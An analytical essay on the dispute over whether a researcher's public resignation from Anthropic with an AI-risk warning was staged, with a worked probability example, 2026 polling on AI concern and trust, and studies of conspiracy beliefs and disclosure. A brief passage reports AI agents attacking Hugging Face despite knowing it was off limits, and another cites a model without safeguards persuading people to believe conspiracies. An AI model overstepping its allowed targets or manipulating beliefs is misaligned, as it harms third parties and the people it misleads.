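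Goertzel's account of Coxon's motives is less well supported. A scholarship at about 23 does not show that someone took a job years later in order to leave it publicly. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and stayed in the field for three years. Someone who wanted to change a laboratory's safety practices from within would more likely have joined its safety team. The Journal's profile supports Goertzel in part, since it places Coxon among London's "rationalists", a community where concern about AI risk is common. But it also reports that he was not a major figure among AI safety advocates and that friends had not thought him especially likely to quit for ethical reasons.

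### Nathan Lambert's case

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that Coxon acted "genuinely and with good intentions" and that the episode was bad for the field. He describes the publicity as "an opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plan in group chats, perhaps on the morning of the post, and asked them to share it, which Lambert calls normal practice. He notes that Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, so the episode "definitely looks like" a well-executed campaign.

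He nevertheless rejects the idea of a conspiracy, mainly because nobody involved, including Coxon, knew the thread would go so viral. That isn't a very strong reason, since publicists seldom know which campaign will succeed, and someone who staged an event would also be surprised by 170 million views. His better explanation is that politicians who saw a rising issue would have joined in without being asked, which accounts for why senators and members of parliament spoke up even if they weren't part of a plan.

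Lambert disagrees with Coxon about the danger. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously. Coxon fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems until progress becomes too fast to control. Lambert expects AI to help greatly with research but to remain limited by factors including weak intuition, human bottlenecks and the cost of computing. He also says that people at the leading laboratories work with "a religious energy" and lose perspective. This would explain how they could be sincere but wrong, a possibility largely missing from both the staging theory and the arguments of Coxon's supporters.

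A reader replied under the essay that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a loss of control without any recursive self-improvement. The agents knew that their target was off limits but very rarely stopped because of it. Lambert thinks the same agents were pursuing their assigned task in ways that nobody expected. They disagree about evidence that anyone can examine, and who booked Coxon's interviews is irrelevant to that disagreement.

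### Weighing three explanations

Comparing three explanations makes the dispute easier to follow. Coxon may have posted spontaneously. He may have resigned sincerely and planned the publicity. Or the resignation may have been staged, with Coxon not believing his own warning and others using him to manipulate the public. The numbers below are invented to show how the evidence works, and readers can replace them with their own. Each percentage below the first row is the chance of seeing that row's evidence if the explanation at the top of the column were true.

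| | Spontaneous post | Sincere, with planned publicity | Staged deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Newspaper briefed early, fast shares by advocates | 2% | 80% | 90% |
| Left before his equity vested | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Interest in long-term risk by 2022 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Denied having help, if a firm was helping | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The briefing and the fast shares lower the probability of a spontaneous post from 30 percent to 1. Planned publicity rises from 50 percent to 68 and staging from 20 to 31, so the ratio between them stays nearly the same. This may be why the discovery of the Journal briefing felt like confirmation to people who suspected staging. Their theory did become more likely, but only because a spontaneous post became much less likely, and the theory that Coxon was sincere and had planned ahead gained more percentage points.

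Coxon's equity, by contrast, lowers the probability of staging to 13 percent, because someone pretending for money would have had a strong reason to wait two more months before leaving. Coxon's earlier beliefs lower it slightly further, to 11 percent, because someone who cared about long-term risk in 2022 is less likely to be faking the concern in 2026. The effect is small because a group that wanted a false messenger would probably recruit among people it knew.

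The denial on Fox News raises staging again, to 19 percent. Sincere people sometimes deny having had help, out of embarrassment or because they misunderstood the question, but the example assumes that a deceiver would do so twice as often. Comparing staging directly with planned publicity gives the whole calculation in one line:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.50}\times\frac{0.90}{0.80}\times\frac{0.10}{0.30}\times\frac{0.40}{0.50}\times\frac{0.40}{0.20}=0.24$$

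After considering the evidence, planned publicity is about four times as likely as staging. A reader who started at 60 percent for staging, 30 percent for planned publicity and 10 percent for a spontaneous post would end at 54 percent for staging, so two reasonable people who start with very different estimates would still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence.

The result depends heavily on the equity he gave up. A deceiver with a political aim might accept that loss to look credible, and fame could help Coxon get the advocacy work he told TIME he wanted. He also kept his equity in OpenAI. If leaving early were just as likely under staging as under sincerity, the probability of staging would be about 41 percent instead of 19. It would help to know how much he gave up, since losing several million dollars would be stronger evidence of sincerity than losing a few thousand.

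The table also leaves out Hubinger, Marks and Benton. They know their own opinions, so a staged deception about what Anthropic's researchers believe would have required them to take part and risk their jobs. If all three were sincere and Coxon was not, the public would have heard an accurate account of their views from a man who did not share them.

### What non-disclosure costs

In the example, the denial counts against Coxon. If he had told Baier that a publicity firm was helping him with interviews, the probability of staging would have ended at about 8 percent instead of 19. The example assumes that a sincere person would say this 80 percent of the time and a deceiver 60 percent. Saying so would have done him little harm, because the Journal's exclusive already showed that he had planned the announcement.

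Coxon had reason to keep quiet about the publicity firm. Thayer was already calling the resignation a publicity operation on the day of the interview, and mentioning the firm would have helped him make that claim. Coxon had also gone from obscurity to national television in a day and may have answered a badly worded question too quickly. But Pirate Wires found out within about two weeks and reported it as concealment, which did more damage than an admission on September 9 would have done.

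A misleading answer about a small matter does the most damage to claims that depend on Coxon's word. Outsiders can't check what executives told him in private, so they have to decide whether he reports such things accurately. The answer matters much less for claims that other people can test. Hubinger has published his own estimate, and METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without Coxon's help.

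Hidden help also makes it hard to count independent voices, as republished newsletter articles do. If DEY. was booking both Coxon and Soares, people who heard the two that week may not have known that one firm arranged both interviews. That would not weaken their arguments, but the firm's scheduling would partly explain the impression that alarm was breaking out everywhere at once.

Other people are harmed too. Lambert worries that supporters of fast development will now dismiss every safety concern as "mass delusion", including cybersecurity concerns that he shares. The next researcher to resign will probably face Baier's question on the first day, and could answer it in one sentence by naming the people who had helped and who was paying them.

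## Effects on public trust

Anyone who leaves an AI company with a warning now speaks to people who have heard such warnings called a hoax, a psyop and a business strategy. It is hard to find out whether those accusations have changed many minds, partly because "trust" can refer to several different attitudes. Four of them matter here:

- concern about AI itself
- support for regulating AI or slowing it down
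- trust in the companies that build AI
- trust in safety advocates, the people and groups who warn about it

A person's concern about AI, trust in safety advocates and support for regulation can change independently. Leo Hohmann fears AI but distrusts both Anthropic and its call for a pause. Another worried person might trust the advocates but oppose regulation because they trust Congress even less than the AI companies. In 2026, American pollsters often asked about concern, regulation and the companies, but hardly ever about the advocates.

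### The autumn 2026 polls

By mid-September, Americans had heard about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down. Polls found widespread concern about AI, though the level depended on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but only 38 percent were very concerned.

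Polls that asked tougher questions found lower figures. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post between October 9 and 13, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A month earlier, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17 percent of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 percent saw a significant risk, for a total of 37 percent. About a third of Americans seem to regard extinction as a serious possibility, and perhaps twice as many feel some unease about it.

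More people worry about other dangers. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from September 16 to 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do so, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

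Pollsters worded their questions about the pace of AI development very differently. Reuters/Ipsos, whose results appear in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, asked whether slowing down would be good or bad. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, gives the exact AP-NORC percentages.

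| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents chose |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2,064 adults | Pause development 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20, 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30 | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, two other options |

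The four percentages in the table measure different things. AP-NORC asked about speed, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to act. Public First offered a pause as the alternative to carrying on, and found the least support of the four. Quinnipiac offered both stopping and slowing down as options, and 77 percent picked one or the other.

CBS found people wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted it stopped completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Those wishes conflict, and people's answers depend on which one the question brings to mind. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards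 even if this slowed development.

### Earlier waves

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and was 53 percent in September. Most of the increase therefore came before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. It's a little surprising that the figure barely changed after such a frightening summer, but the question is about daily life, where few people encounter rogue AI agents.

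Reuters/Ipsos recorded a small rise over the summer. In September, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August margin was similar, the margin on the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$$

points, so a rise of three could be chance.

Other surveys also found that attitudes towards AI worsened early in the year. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years. Its *AI Topline* (2026) reported that 42 percent expected a negative effect and 17 percent a positive one. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. That improvement is hard to reconcile with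 David Sacks's claim that donors' money had created the distrust, since the donors were spending heavily throughout.

In a May 9–11 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64 percent. The difference doesn't show that opinion softened, because YouGov recruits volunteers while AP-NORC selects its panel at random, and the two may have asked the question in different contexts.

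### Trust in the companies and in the people who warn

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found in September that 24 percent trusted them a lot or some, 29 percent "not so much" and 45 percent not at all. Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 for CNBC in the summer, and most distrusted each technology leader on the list. Distrust ranged from 65 percent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 percent for Alex Karp of Palantir, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*.

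About 76 percent distrusted Amodei, who had done more than any other chief executive on the list to warn about AI, compared with around 70 percent for Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. This is weak evidence that his warnings reduced trust in him, because 74 percent distrusted Sundar Pichai, who rarely gives such warnings. Nadella's trust and distrust figures also add up to 100 percent, which suggests that respondents had no way to say they didn't know. Many young people probably had to judge Amodei despite having barely heard of him.

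People may also distrust company leaders for opposite reasons. Some may distrust Amodei because, like Sacks, they think he exaggerates the danger, and others because they think he and his colleagues hide how bad it is, as Coxon alleged. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (November 13, 2026) asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group, so its ratings can't separate the two complaints. They also cover both Amodei and Huang, who mostly played the danger down.

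CBS came closer to the subject of this dispute in a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults on May 13–15, which asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that big majorities named giving themselves more power and replacing human workers, while smaller majorities named scientific and medical advances and making tasks easier. People were therefore willing to credit the companies with both selfish and decent motives. But the question did not cover why some companies warn against AI, which is what the conspiracy narratives are about.

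The closest evidence on trust in advocates comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the consulting firm Bryson Gillette conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an interested party, published the results. When asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, respondents most often named AI researchers at universities and international bodies. Some also named researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody.

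In the survey, 30 percent of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects trusted nobody, as did 29 percent of conservatives and 35 percent of those who had never used AI. Many people who worry a lot about AI therefore do not trust even those who share the worry. The survey took place before Sacks's accusations and Coxon's resignation, so neither could have caused these results.

"AI researchers at non-profits" is only a rough stand-in for safety advocates. It covers both Yoshua Bengio's laboratory and critics of the extinction debate, and it leaves out campaigners such as PauseAI. Bryson Gillette's wording may also have nudged people on other questions. Before asking about superhuman AI, the firm told them that many researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. It also included the opposing case, that such AI could bring enormous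 benefits, but a sceptic would have reason to want a different pollster to repeat the poll.

No national poll published by early December 2026 appears to have asked whether people think the warnings about AI are sincere or coordinated. Pollsters could do this fairly cheaply, and it would be more useful to ask about sincerity and coordination separately. They could ask whether company leaders who warn of danger mostly believe it, mostly say it for advantage, or both, and then ask the same about researchers who don't work for a company.

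### Why high support does not show that the narratives failed

Polls measure the combined effect of everything people have heard, so the accusations may have had an effect despite majorities this large and the growing concern described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If the events of the summer raised support for a slowdown and the accusations lowered it by a smaller amount, support would still have risen.

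The effect could also matter even if it is too small for a national poll to detect. As a hypothetical example, if one adult in five heard that the warnings are staged, and this lowered support for a slowdown by 10 points in that group, national support would fall by 2 points. Reuters/Ipsos would have found 55 percent instead of 57, a difference smaller than its 3-point margin of error.

Some narratives probably increase support for regulation while others reduce it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. If these links are causal, which a single survey can't establish, a story that makes people distrust the companies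 should increase support for regulation, and Greenfield's story about world government should reduce it. Someone who hears both might come to trust the government and the companies less without changing their view on regulation.

Another possibility is that the narratives mainly affect trust in advocates, which pollsters have neglected. That could matter later even if support for regulation is high today, because a voter who wants AI regulated but thinks every expert witness is paid by an interested party has no good way to tell a strong bill from a weak one.

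Researchers could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning people to read a warning about AI, the same warning followed by an accusation that it was staged, or something unrelated, and then asking them about all four attitudes. Hoes and Gilardi used a similar design to test whether extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested accusations against AI safety advocates this way.

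### Party cues

Most people have little time to study AI policy, and on unfamiliar subjects they often adopt the views of politicians they already support, which political scientists call following a party cue. Trump briefly gave a clear cue on September 14, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The word implies that somebody is faking, so he was promoting a version of the staging story.

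Like Trump, technology figures questioned the motives behind Amodei's September 12 essay within hours of its publication, Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Sacks, who still advised the president on technology, wrote "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", and said that demanding a preferred set of rules in exchange for stopping would look like blackmail. Polling for most of the autumn surveys began in the two weeks after these remarks.

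Some of those surveys found a clear party gap. In the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But Public First, which sorted people by their 2024 vote, found that 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS found that views did not closely follow party. The gap seems to grow when people have to say how serious the risk is or what to do about it.

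AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's May poll, the gap was only 9 points, 77 percent to 68 percent. Trump's remark may have moved Republicans, or the difference may come from the pollsters' methods. These figures are not enough to tell which. YouGov could resolve much of the uncertainty by asking its May question again.

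Many Republicans ignored the cue. More than half told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, and 54 percent told Ipsos that the government was doing too little to regulate it. According to The Pulse of NH, 80 percent of "MAGA" Republicans, who make up about six in ten of the party, approved of Trump's handling of AI, as did 49 percent of the others, or roughly 68 percent of all Republicans. Since 68 and 54 add up to 122, at least a fifth of Republicans must approve of how Trump handles AI while also thinking that the government regulates it too little. Republicans were also hearing from Steve Bannon and Ted Cruz, who took the danger seriously.

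Trump then changed his tone. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, at the summit in Shenzhen, he again attacked heavy regulation. He may have been responding to public opinion more than shaping it. A month before an election, the Los Angeles Times reported that 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI.

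In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and in the ABC poll 49 percent trusted neither. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in the Los Angeles Times story, wants regulation and is frustrated that Trump opposes it, but doubts that the Democrats would do better. People like her have no obvious politician to follow on AI, so podcasts and newsletters may influence them more.

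### What experiments on other subjects found

Psychologists and political scientists have tested how conspiracy claims about vaccines, the climate and government statistics affect the people who hear them. In *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Parents' Vaccination Intentions* (2014), Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas gave 188 people material that supported anti-vaccine conspiracy theories, material that refuted them, or neither, then asked how likely they would be to vaccinate an imaginary child. Those who had read the conspiracy material were less willing than the other two groups. They also saw vaccines as more dangerous, felt more powerless and trusted the authorities less, and these attitudes statistically accounted for the difference in willingness.

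*The Social Consequences of Conspiracism* (2014) reports two similar experiments. Among 168 participants, reading that governments were involved in secret plots reduced people's intention to take part in politics, compared with reading a refutation. Among 214 others, reading that climate change was a hoax reduced their intention to cut their carbon footprint. Feelings of powerlessness partly explained both effects.

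In *The Conspiracy-Effect* (2015), Sander van der Linden assigned 316 Americans to watch a two-minute clip presenting global warming as a conspiracy, watch an inspiring clip about climate action, or do an unrelated task. People who saw the conspiracy clip were less likely to think scientists widely agree that humans are warming the planet. They were also less likely to sign a petition or to expect to donate to or volunteer for a charity in the next six months.

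These samples are small. If the vaccine experiment's three groups were equal, each had about 63 people, and two groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about 17 percentage points to be statistically significant. For van der Linden's groups of about 105, the threshold is around 14 points. Ratings on a scale are somewhat more sensitive. Still, small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because a modest effect reaches significance only when chance exaggerates it. The direction of the results is therefore better established than their size.

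In *Do I Think BLS Data are BS?* (2015), Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick studied how a conspiracy claim affects trust in government. In 2012, some people alleged that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the American unemployment rate, had manipulated the figures for political gain. Participants who read this allegation lost trust in government, including in institutions that had nothing to do with unemployment figures. The loss was smaller when the researchers first asked participants whether they believed the allegation. Einstein and Glick concluded that the question made people think about the claim instead of simply absorbing it.

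Asking poll respondents whether warnings about AI are staged could change their answers to later questions about trust, so pollsters should ask half the sample about trust first.

### What may not carry over to AI

The vaccine and climate experiments concern claims that contradict well-established findings, whereas claims about AI risk are mostly forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used an ensemble of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, it found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones, and opponents seldom disagreed about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today, but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover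 from a failure. Becoming more sceptical of Yampolskiy's forecast may therefore not be a mistake, while coming to doubt the safety of a well-tested vaccine usually is.

The outcomes also differ. Parents decide about vaccines and households decide about their energy use, but hardly anyone can personally slow down AI. The relevant behaviours are voting, writing to a legislator and giving money, which are closer to the petition in van der Linden's study and the political intentions that Jolley and Douglas measured.

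Someone persuaded that climate change is a hoax will normally worry less about it, but a reader of Hohmann's newsletter may come away more afraid of AI, since he objects to the companies that build it. AI conspiracy stories also contain more documented fact than the ones psychologists usually test. A firm reportedly booked Coxon's interviews, and donors fund many of the advocacy groups. An experiment that used a purely invented accusation would be poor evidence of what happens when people learn something true and draw too large a conclusion from it.

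The loss of trust that Einstein and Glick found seems the result most likely to carry over, because it didn't depend on the details of the allegation. If it does, an accusation against Anthropic could damage trust in a university researcher who has never taken its money. Nobody has measured this for AI.

### Correcting beliefs with an AI

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, found that facts can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had long doubted. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue against that evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated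 subject with the model.

Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. The conversation did not reduce belief in real conspiracies that participants had named, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra drug experiments.

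Later work tested whether people respond to the evidence or to the fact that an AI presents it. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by similar amounts in both groups. *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), by Costello and colleagues, reports experiments with 2,724 Americans in which a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it.

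Using a chatbot to rebut conspiracy beliefs about AI is a problem because a person who thinks OpenAI invents dangers for profit would be hearing the rebuttal from OpenAI's own product. The company has an interest in the outcome, and the user can't see how it trained the model to talk about the company. Boissin's finding that the label made no difference is only partly reassuring, because those conversations weren't about AI companies. HotHardware reported that 76 percent of respondents to the March Quinnipiac poll were sceptical of AI's accuracy even on ordinary matters.

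It is also unclear what the model should argue. Someone might believe that Coxon had professional help with his publicity, that Jaan Tallinn funds groups that shared the thread, and that the whole affair was therefore an act. An honest model would have to confirm most of this and dispute only the conclusion. Measuring success by how far the person's overall belief fell would reward a model for talking people out of the true parts. Researchers would do better to ask about coordination, concealment, sincerity and hidden aims separately, and to count a success when each belief moves towards the evidence.

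Facts can settle some of these questions, such as who paid for a video, but not how dangerous AI will be in ten years. Koçak and colleagues propose a more modest use for AI here, which is to show where two people disagree and leave the judgment to the reader. In their data, 76 percent of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Accusations of staging usually rest on the unstated premise that people who plan their publicity must be pretending, and it is quite easy to see that this is false once someone writes it down.

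If researchers test AI dialogues on this subject, they could reduce the conflict of interest by running a downloadable model on their own computers, publishing the instructions they gave it, and having it link to documents that participants can check. They should also compare it with a human who has no stake in the industry. Finding a model from a company with no view on the slowdown might be harder, since most of the large companies have taken a side.

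### Disclosing help in advance

Advocates could disclose who is paying and helping them before anyone asks, which is simpler than correcting people afterwards. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) tested the principle with mock juries in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. When a lawyer revealed a damaging fact about their own side first, jurors held it against them less than when the opponent revealed it. A likely reason is that when the opponent reveals it, jurors learn both the fact and that the other side tried to hide it. Because of Coxon's denial on Fox News, the public learned both from the report about his publicity firm.

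An advocate who discloses all their funding may at first look worse than an opponent who discloses none. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, for example, could add up the safety donors' grants more easily because the donors had published them. Disclosure rules that applied to both sides would be fairer than relying on voluntary disclosure.

Disclosure can also be misused. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even more inflated advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Naming a funder therefore doesn't prove honesty or replace evidence that others can check.

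Someone who resigns publicly could disclose the useful facts in a few lines at the end of their first post: who knew beforehand, which firm is arranging interviews and who pays it, any grants from groups with a position on AI, and what equity they still hold. Journalists could ask for the same facts from those who call the resignation a stunt. Nobody has yet tested how audiences would react to such disclosures. Researchers could show one group a warning about AI with the disclosure attached, a second group the warning without it, and a third the warning without it followed by a critic's exposure of the same facts, then ask all three groups whether they trust the person who gave the warning.
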